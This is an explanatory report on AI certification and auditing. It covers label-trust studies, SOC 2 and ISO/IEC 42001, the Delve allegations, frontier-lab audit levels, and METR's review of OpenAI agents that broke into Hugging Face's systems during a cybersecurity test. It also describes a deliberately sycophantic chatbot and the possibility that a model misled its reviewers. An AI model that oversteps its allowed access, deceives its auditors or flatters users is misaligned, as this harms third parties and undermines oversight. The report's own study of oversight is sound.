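A smaller penalty can keep auditors honest if the audited firm doesn't choose them. Suppose a lenient report earns an auditor 10 in future business, and back-checks expose one false report in five. The penalty for getting caught then has to be above 50. If someone else assigns the auditors, leniency brings no future business, so a much smaller penalty is enough unless the firm offers a bribe. Even with random assignment, an auditor who faces no checks can save money by not doing the work.

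Re-checking therefore seems to matter most, and independent assignment almost as much, because it makes a given amount of re-checking more effective. But re-checking was unusually easy in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet a few days later. A second AI auditor could also repeat a test on the same version of a model, with the same access. A judgement about whether a developer's managers take safety seriously would be harder to re-check, since two honest auditors might disagree.

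## Whether people rely more on AI systems that carry a label

An honest audit doesn't help a trustworthy firm if the people who see the label ignore it. The hospital in the earlier examples used Bayes' rule to work out how much weight to give a label, but ordinary users may give it none or too much. Researchers have mostly studied this by describing an invented AI system to people, with or without a label, and asking how much they would trust it.

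### Two early studies that disagreed

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) used an existing Swiss certificate, the Digital Trust Label, which covers 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Their 302 participants matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendation, and rated both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same two systems again, this time as certified.

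| Average rating | Before | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four increases were statistically significant, with effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations. Even so, people trusted a certified high-stakes system less than an uncertified low-stakes one. The study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without a label. Between the two ratings, Scharowski and colleagues asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so participants could easily guess the purpose of the second rating.

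A year later, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, reported that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system. Trust did rise when participants trusted the institution that issued the seal. They understood seals for *formal verification* least but wanted them most. (Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every possible input.)

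Wischnewski and colleagues explained their result with a *trust tipping point*, an idea from a 2020 study of website seals. Later papers describe the idea in two ways. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) write in *Formal verification for roboadvisors* that a label raises trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging the Communication Gap* that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect when trustworthiness is very low or very high.

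Bayes' rule predicts roughly the second version. If 90% of trustworthy vendors and 10% of untrustworthy ones pass an audit, passing raises a 0.25 probability of trustworthiness to 0.75, but raises 0.01 only to 0.08 and 0.95 only to 0.99. In general, if trustworthy vendors are k times as likely to pass, the label raises the probability most when the odds of trustworthiness start at 1 to √k.

The Swiss ratings loosely fit this pattern. The label raised trust more in the high-stakes systems, which started near the middle of the scale, but trust in the low-stakes systems had less room to rise, which could also explain the difference. Neither this survey nor the later experiments with certificates described below varied how trustworthy the system seemed before people saw the label, so the tipping point remains a guess for AI.

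### A label that lowers trust in other systems

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that avoid the problem of repeated ratings by showing the label to only some participants. In the first two, people recruited largely through social media imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to screen applicants, and rated the system on seven-point scales.

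In the first experiment, with 128 participants, a simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and the intention to use it by 1.10. The second experiment, with 232 participants, also tested a detailed label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The detailed label raised trust in competence by 2.63 points and the simple one by 2.06.

For the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues recruited 846 people to match the UK population in gender, age and ethnicity. Each participant rated two systems. One group saw the detailed label on system A only, and the other saw no label on either.

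| Average rating, 1–7 | Label on A only | No labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in A's competence | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Intention to use A | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Trust in B's competence | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use B | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The detailed label's effect on system A was less than a third as large as in the second experiment, which suggests that the social media samples inflated it. The effect was about the same whether the system screened applicants or recommended music, unlike in the Swiss survey.

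Participants trusted system B a little less when system A had a label, much like the unlabelled vendor in the hospital example. But they read in the description that B had no certification label, whereas buyers might not notice a missing label on their own. De Almeida and colleagues also randomised the order of the two systems, so about half of the first group apparently rated B before seeing A's label. That makes the cause of the drop harder to identify.

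Participants in the third experiment read that a certified system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy" and that a panel of experts had verified this. The ratings therefore mainly show that people accept such a statement when they have no other evidence. The experiments also didn't check whether participants understood the label, and measured only what participants said they would do.

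The word "trustworthy" probably doesn't explain much of a label's effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read about driver-assistance systems described as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The wording made no significant difference to how they judged three driving scenarios, although they found "trustworthy" systems easier to use and more benevolent. Both words are favourable, so the comparison can't show whether either is better than no description.

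### Stated trust and imaginary investments

Tausch and colleagues asked 520 participants in Germany both how much they trusted a system and how much money they would give it. Participants were to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest any part of it. The rest would go into an account that lost value to inflation and fees.

One group dealt with an AI adviser called FinBot and was told nothing about its quality. A second group read that the AI department of TÜV, a German organisation well known for car inspections, had certified FinBot. A third read that FinBot had been formally verified, with a proof that its results took clients' risk preferences and goals into account. The fourth dealt with a certified human adviser.

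| | FinBot, no assurance | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1–5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |
| Share investing nothing | 5.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three versions of FinBot. Differences as large as those between the three average investments would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54), and a test based on ranks gave a similar result (p = 0.42). Tausch and colleagues treat the higher median as a strong hint that verification is "decisive for investment behavior", the question in their paper's title, but these tests don't support that.

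The €15,000 gap between the medians looks large partly because participants favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few people choosing a different sum could move the median a long way. The averages for the verified and unassured versions differ by only about €4,300. Because investments varied so widely, the true effect of verification could plausibly be anything from a €3,000 decrease to a €12,000 increase in the average investment. Tausch and colleagues suggest that labels might affect behaviour without people noticing, but the experiment hasn't established that behaviour differed.

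Participants who said they trusted their adviser more also invested more, and trust accounted for about 24% of the variation in investments. The labels had no detectable effect on either trust or investment. Verification did raise people's ratings of how well they understood FinBot, from 2.95 to 3.30 on a five-point scale, even though few of them could have followed a mathematical proof.

The wording may explain why this certificate had so little effect when the one de Almeida and colleagues tested had a large one. Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification showed FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but did not ensure that it worked correctly. URAC's health care accreditation carries a similar disclaimer. If the caveat made the difference, part of a certificate's appeal depends on people not knowing its limits. But the studies also used different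 tasks and samples, so settling this would take an experiment that varies only the caveat. The result does suggest that a well-known issuer isn't enough to make a certificate effective, since few German certifiers are better known than TÜV.

Next, half the participants read that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year, in both cases partly because of the market. Afterwards, the two groups differed in trust by 1.25 standard deviations, far more than the difference any of the labels had made. Tausch and colleagues had expected a loss to reduce trust more if the adviser was certified or verified, but found no clear sign of this.

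The money was imaginary, and participants received the same €3.07 whatever they chose. People might study a certificate more carefully if their own savings depended on it.

### Warning labels on a chatbot that flatters

A label can also be unfavourable and appear while people are using the system. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot was *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users even when they were wrong, because the researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

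One group saw no label, and the other three each saw a different banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table shows how much each of these three groups differed from the group without a label, in standard deviations.

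| Outcome | AI, not human | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

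The two warnings about flattery significantly changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how right they thought they were or whether they meant to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection.

The warnings' effects on perceptions were also small, which makes the contrast less sharp. The longest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they had been right by 0.09, but only the first effect is statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the results don't rule out an effect of that size from either flattery warning on people's belief that they had been right. The evidence on making amends is firmer, since any improvement from the longest warning was probably below 0.1.

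The reliance threshold rests on the assumption that people who trust a system less will act on its advice less. In this experiment, participants trusted the chatbot somewhat less but still took much the same view of their conflict. They did say they were less likely to use it again, so a warning may do more to keep people away from a system than to protect them while they use it.

### What a partner is and how it will behave

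Only the two stronger banners, which told people how the system would behave, changed what people thought. The mildest banner told them only what they were talking to. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) also tested a label that identified what people were interacting with, in a group experiment reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Three people and a computer program played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, everyone received 100 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.375 to each of the four players. Participants earned real money.

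Mutzner and colleagues told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Among the 236 participants they analysed, contributions differed by an estimated 0.4 tokens. A test they had not planned in advance ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. The label also made no detectable difference when participants later played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

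The program contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Participants didn't know which strategy it would use, and they saw only the group's total after each round. Even the strategy made no significant difference to how much they gave, so it is not surprising that the fourth player's name made none either.

An audit label is meant to indicate how a partner will behave, like the information that de Oliveira and colleagues gave their subjects. The finding about human and AI teammates therefore doesn't show that people would ignore a certificate. A partner's identity can still matter if people take it as a clue to behaviour. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

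### What users think a label attests

People can respond strongly to a label and still misunderstand it. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label and compared what they expected each category to cover with its official definition. Eleven understood the security category correctly, but only two understood "fair user interaction". Some also wanted information about the AI's accuracy and worried that a label without it could lead to blind trust. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which a seal meant to cover online shops' business and security practices also raised buyers' expectations of the products.

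The certificate experiments can't show whether such mistakes lead people to rely on bad systems. The job screener and FinBot existed only as descriptions, so no participant could discover that a certified system was unreliable. FinBot's losses are the closest thing to a sign of unreliability, but five years of losses in a falling market are weak evidence of its quality.

*Certified But Imperfect*, an April 2026 conference paper by Wischnewski and other colleagues, studied unreliable systems with certificates. The paper is listed in RC Trust's *Portrait of Magdalena Wischnewski*. According to a summary on the website OwnYourAI, users lost more trust in an unreliable system if it was certified, because it fell further short of their expectations. A certifier that passes unreliable systems may therefore harm the developers it was supposed to help, once users find out.

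Users often lack the means to check an AI system's quality even after using it, as *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) points out. Its experiment varied the share of low-quality systems in a simulated market and how much participants learned about each system, then compared their choices with those of someone who follows Bayes' rule. Hidden differences in quality discouraged people from adopting AI, while even partial disclosure could improve their decisions. A similar experiment could vary a certificate's false pass rate and test whether people stop relying on the label, as the hospital did, when it becomes too weak.

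## Certificates that AI vendors and deployers already carry

The participants in these studies were given only a short description, whereas a company buying AI software can often ask the vendor for the document behind a label. Three labels in commercial use are ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI; SOC 2, under which an accountant reports on a company's security controls; and AIUC-1, an insurance-linked standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

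### What the auditors examine

An organisation that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 has a *management system* for AI, meaning a set of structures, processes and controls for developing or using it. ISO and IEC publish the standard, and separate certification bodies decide who meets it. A certification body typically needs accreditation, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024). Accreditors include the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

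The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that some early drafts of AI management standards deliberately did not define "responsible" development. The drafts covered how organisations make and carry out decisions, but not whether those decisions should aim for safety, efficiency or profit. Two vendors could both conform to such a standard even if one tolerated far more errors than the other.

TechInformed writes that the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, describes a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination as a report on controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The AICPA also expects the accountants who perform these examinations to be independent "in fact and appearance". The examination produces an audit report, not a certificate, although vendors may advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

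| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | How an organisation manages AI | An organisation's controls over its services and its customers' data |
| Who issues the result | A certification body | An independent licensed accountant |
| Who vouches for the issuer | An accreditation body | The authority that licenses accountants |
| Form of the result | Certificate | Report |
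| Does it certify how well a model performs? | No | No |

### Reading the scope

Every certificate or report has a scope, which defines the activities and systems the auditor examined. If the sepsis vendor shows the hospital an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope is "development and maintenance of clinical prediction software", that scope limits what the hospital can conclude from the certificate.

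| What the hospital wants to know | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| Did the vendor manage its AI development in an orderly way? | Yes, when the certifier examined it |
| Is the sepsis alarm accurate? | Only indirectly, if well-managed vendors tend to build accurate alarms |
| Is last month's new version as good as the old one? | Only that the vendor had procedures for managing its development work |
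| Does the developer of the underlying model manage its work well? | Nothing, because that company's work is outside the scope |
| Will the hospital's own staff use the alarm properly? | Nothing, for the same reason |

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises buyers to check whether a SOC 2 report leaves out systems they depend on, how old its observation period is, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest.

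The scope of an audit matters because one that covered only a company's cloud service would miss an attack like the one on LiteLLM in March 2026. LiteLLM makes software that gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models, and it described itself on its website as certified under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a standard for information security. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of its Python package, which were designed to steal passwords and access keys and were available for about 40 minutes. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner, and that its cloud service was not affected because it did not depend on the compromised package.

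Good controls make breaches rarer but don't rule them out, so the breach doesn't prove that LiteLLM's auditors made a mistake. Suppose 2% of companies with good controls and 6% of those with poor controls suffer a breach in a given year. If a buyer was 90% confident after reading a vendor's report that its controls were good, a breach should reduce that confidence to 75%.

### What holders get in return

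The most obvious benefit of a certificate is access to customers that won't deal with an unaudited vendor. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes how SOC 2 became effectively mandatory without a law requiring it. Large companies began to require independent evidence of security from their suppliers, who then required it from their own suppliers.

When nearly every vendor needs a label, having it may be only weak evidence that a vendor is trustworthy. Suppose 95% of trustworthy vendors and 80% of untrustworthy ones have a SOC 2 report. If half of all vendors are trustworthy, a vendor with a report has a 54% chance of being trustworthy, and a vendor without one has a 20% chance. Buyers can then use the report to screen out vendors that lack one, but it gives them little reason to trust the rest.

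It is unclear how much business a SOC 2 report brings in. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*, describes billboards from the compliance company Scytale, which told AI start-ups that prospective customers were asking for SOC 2 reports the start-ups didn't have. Scytale's claim that start-ups lose deals this way is plausible, but the company has an interest in making it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues don't estimate how many contracts companies win because of SOC 2 either. Comparing sales at companies with and without a report wouldn't settle the question, because companies tend to pay for an audit when they already expect to sell to large customers.

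Investors' opinions are also weak evidence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought their firm had expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good.

A report can save a vendor work even if it doesn't change anyone's trust. For a hypothetical vendor with 40 customers, a shared report that cuts the time spent answering each customer's security questions from three days to one would save 80 days.

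An audit also lets a vendor have its weaknesses examined without publishing them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's limitations shows its weaknesses to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a company that discloses little avoids this exposure. LiteLLM's enterprise customers could request its audit reports, but other users could see only the claim that it was certified.

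### When the certifier also insures

Insurance could be a more valuable benefit, because some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. It could also make the certificate more credible, because an insurer is a guarantor in Coleman's sense and has to pay claims if it misjudges a firm.

Suppose 100 trustworthy and 100 untrustworthy firms apply for a certificate that comes with insurance. The premium is 6 per firm, and expected claims are 2 for a trustworthy firm and 20 for an untrustworthy one. Careful audits cost 200 more in total than careless ones and reduce the false pass rate from 30% to 10%. They therefore keep out 20 more untrustworthy firms, each of which would have cost the insurer an expected 14 more in claims than it paid in premiums. The insurer saves 280 by spending 200, so careful audits are worthwhile. A certifier that doesn't insure the firms would spend the 200 without saving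 anything on claims.

This incentive depends on the terms of the policy. If a cap on payouts reduces expected claims from an untrustworthy firm to 10, each such firm costs the insurer only 4 more than its premium. Keeping out 20 of them saves 80, which is less than careful audits cost. The insurer also has no financial reason to look for harms that the policy excludes. Anyone who treats an insurance-linked certificate as evidence therefore needs to know what the policy covers and whether the insurer bears the losses itself or passes them to another company.

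*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and the AICPA announced a joint certification in October 2026, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. That description is the sellers' own, and "business risk" may be narrower than what a patient or customer cares about, since harm to outsiders is a risk to a business mainly when it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

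### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up with a last reported valuation of $300 million, automates the work of obtaining SOC 2 reports and other evidence of compliance. In March 2026, an anonymous poster using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former client, accused Delve of fabricating evidence of security controls and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) notes that Delve's clients included companies that handle US patients' health data, which federal law protects.

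Delve denied the allegations. On 20 March it said that it did not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issued the final reports, and that customers could use their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Inc., a business magazine, reported that Delve attributed similarities between reports to standard industry templates. In April its founders said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign.

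In Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, founder and chief executive Karun Kaushik also acknowledged that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". He announced a new network of auditors and offered every customer a free repeat audit and a *penetration test*, in which specialists try to break into a system. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, parted ways with the company. The news reports from March and April contain accusations and denials, but no finding by a court, a regulator or a professional body.

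Some Delve customers replaced their certificates. LiteLLM had used Delve twice to obtain certifications, DigitalToday reports. On 30 March it announced that it would redo its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and choose an independent auditor itself. *LiteLLM + Vanta*, the announcement by chief executive Krrish Dholakia, does not mention Delve. LiteLLM later said in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the recertification was complete, but that announcement mentions only the SOC 2 report. A Type 2 report covers how controls worked over a period of time. Two other clients, Wispr Flow and 11x, also announced moves to competitors, according to Inc.

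Whether or not the allegations are true, even a small share of fake audits can make a label useless if buyers can't tell which ones are fake. Suppose some vendors in the original hospital example, where the false pass rate was 10%, switch to an auditor who passes everyone. Once about one in seven of both the trustworthy and the untrustworthy vendors do so, a label no longer raises the probability that a vendor is trustworthy to the hospital's threshold of 0.8. If only untrustworthy vendors use that auditor, the limit is almost the same, at 14%.

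Buyers who know which auditor signed a report can discount the reports they doubt without discounting the rest. But honest customers of a suspect auditor lose the benefit of their certificates and may have to pay for another audit. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them.

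A buyer with only one report would struggle to detect a fake. Mondaq suggests that zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations should raise suspicion. If each of 100 companies had a 5% chance of an incident worth reporting, all 100 would have a clean record only 0.6% of the time. Someone has to compare many reports to notice this, just as the suspicious readings in Gujarat became obvious only when researchers looked at many plants together.

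Compliance platforms that recommend auditors also create a potential conflict of interest. In the earlier example, an auditor with 10 in future business at stake would stay honest only if the penalty exceeded 50. If a platform supplies 50 such clients and could send them all elsewhere, an unfavourable report could put 500 at risk. With the same chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed 2,500. By choosing its own auditor, LiteLLM avoids this problem, but the choice stays with the audited firm, as in Gujarat before the reform.

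### Certifying processes or outcomes

Even an honest audit of a vendor's procedures may not show whether the product will do more good than harm, which is the buyer's main question. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council, argue that current certificates and standards largely leave this question unanswered. They distinguish *outputs*, such as a model's score on a test, from *outcomes*, which are the effects of using the system on people and institutions. They compare AI with cars, whose buyers rely on safety tests and later accident records as well as evidence that the manufacturer followed good procedures.

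One paper uses public documents to rate ten AI governance instruments, including laws, standards and labels, as strong, partial or none on several criteria. None of the ten was rated strong on impact. ISO/IEC 42001 was rated strong on assurance and on coverage of a system's life cycle, but "none" on impact and on providing a signal the market can use. Only the Digital Trust Label, which the Swiss survey tested, was rated strong as a market signal. These ratings are the authors' judgements and don't measure how buyers behave.

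Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a certificate with several tiers. The lowest would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already collect, such as test results and incident records, and higher tiers would require progressively stronger evidence of benefit. The tiers follow the way medicine ranks evidence, from expert opinion up to randomised trials. They also want regular checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent results, which could partly serve the purpose that back-checks served in Gujarat.

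Their argument shows that a vendor can have good procedures and a useless product, but not how often this happens. If 70% of certified vendors and 40% of uncertified ones had a product that worked well, a certificate of process would still be useful to buyers. A label can also matter commercially without certifying outcomes. SOC 2, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite as an example of successful adoption, is a report on controls.

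Another difficulty is that outcomes depend on where and how someone uses the system, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves emphasise. Suppose a sepsis alarm detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis. On a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis, 47% of alarms are correct, but this falls to 14% on a ward where 2% have it, and staff there may start to ignore the alarms. The software is the same on both wards, so a certificate based on outcomes on one could mislead staff on the other.

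Certifying each deployment separately would deal with this, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to evaluate deployed systems instead of models alone. But separate certification would be expensive and slow. Suppose an alarm reduces deaths among sepsis patients from 20% to 18%. A trial would need about 6,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital that treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year would need 12 years to enroll that many, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model many times.

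Certifiers could pool results from many similar hospitals, or measure something that changes sooner, such as how quickly patients receive treatment. The vendor's certificate could then list the settings in which the alarm had worked, and each hospital would only have to check that its own wards were similar. Existing labels don't require this. The Joint Commission's certification covers how a hospital manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the vendor does, so a hospital and its vendor could both be certified without anyone having checked whether the alarm helps patients there.

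## Audits of frontier developers, from proposal to practice in 2026

A hospital and its software vendor can both be certified and still depend on a language model that neither certifier examined. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of the companies developing the most capable models. Auditors would see information these companies don't publish, check their claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with the law, industry standards and the companies' own policies. The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These research organisations have since agreed to examine models inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

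### Four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits by *AI Assurance Level* (AAL), which measures how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, not how safe the company is. A high-level audit could therefore find that a company's security is terrible. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon after that.

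| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs, internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems, decisions and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
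| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor can test a model with its safety filters switched off and read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, but relies on what the company says for most other information. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would miss abilities that take unusual skill to bring out, and it couldn't detect a second model that the company hadn't mentioned. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at this level. METR received the unredacted report, a draft internal critique of it and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees.

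At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It repeats some of the company's tests, reads records of past release decisions and asks staff in several departments how they made those decisions in practice. It also confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. These checks can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked test results, but the auditor still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

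An AAL-3 auditor may investigate anything that concerns it. It monitors major training runs as they happen and tracks the company's computing power, because a large secret training run would leave some of that power unaccounted for. The audit relies on the assumption that this monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

AAL-4 is for relying parties that expect cheating, such as the United States and China if they had to verify an agreement on AI safety. Several independently selected teams would inspect facilities at short notice, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and use logs that show if they have been altered. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

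### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that it protects its model's *weights* from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. At each of the four levels, an outsider could believe roughly the following about this claim.

| Level | What an outsider could believe after a favourable audit |
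|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The developer has security policies, and its description of them has no glaring gaps |
| AAL-2 | The protections existed, and staff followed the policies, wherever the auditor looked |
| AAL-3 | The protections cover every significant copy of the weights and still work, unless the deception is very sophisticated |
| AAL-4 | The same, even if the developer is doing everything it can to deceive the auditors |

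At any level, a thief could still steal the weights by exploiting a flaw that neither the developer nor the auditors know about.

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to find fraud. Suppose 1,000 developers make the claim about their weights. Of these, 600 are careful, 300 are careless, and 100 know their security is poor and hide it. All the careful developers pass. The numbers of careless and dishonest developers that pass are assumed for illustration.

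| Level | Careless developers that pass | Deceptive developers that pass | Probability that a developer that passed is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 210 | 100 | 0.66 |
| AAL-2 | 60 | 100 | 0.79 |
| AAL-3 | 10 | 20 | 0.95 |
| AAL-4 | 2 | 2 | 0.99 |

With these numbers, AAL-2 falls just short of the hospital's threshold of 0.8. A more thorough search for mistakes would raise the probability above 0.8, but to at most 600/700, or 0.86, because the 100 deceptive developers would still pass even if AAL-2 auditors caught all 300 careless ones. Someone who needs to be 95% sure therefore needs an audit that can detect deception, or some other reason to think deception is rare.

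### Auditing the company and keeping findings current

The theft of weights also illustrates why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. Testing a model's answers can't show who has access to the servers that store it. Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company's overall risk.

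An audit can miss risks in several ways. The auditor may examine a well-guarded public product while the company uses a riskier model internally, or may test a model with different filters and tools from the ones customers get. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when a program has it carry out a long series of actions.

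Because findings can go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level if any of them changes materially. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the product for day-to-day changes.

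There is no consensus yet on how large a change has to be to require a new review, and small changes add up. If each update has a 2% chance of invalidating an audit finding, the finding has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 updates. But auditors could hardly keep up if every update triggered a new review.

The proposal also aims to move away from having companies pay their own auditors, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. At a minimum, an auditor's pay must not depend on its findings. Auditors would also disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. No single client should provide too much of an auditor's income. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15% of yearly fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect this is too strict for a field with so few potential clients. At AAL-3,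 someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

METR already refuses payment for its evaluations of developers' models, though it accepts access and free use of the models (METR, *Featured Research*). One of its 2026 reviews is a good test of how independent this makes it. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders study what the agents had done: Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked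 under.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, so they spent six days on its premises in total. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought.

Outsiders who depend on a company for data have to worry that it left something out. Wijk and colleagues checked for this by drawing a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent each other and looking for the senders in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This test for selective disclosure takes little effort, but it works only if the list of messages is complete. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the list, though they couldn't rule it out.

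The review had other limits. In July, METR had published a list of what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. According to The Decoder, it includes the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. Wijk and colleagues had interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. The review's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

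Wijk and colleagues also had too much to read and left most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the review. In return, the report opens with a statement that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can therefore at least tell whether the reviewers felt censored.

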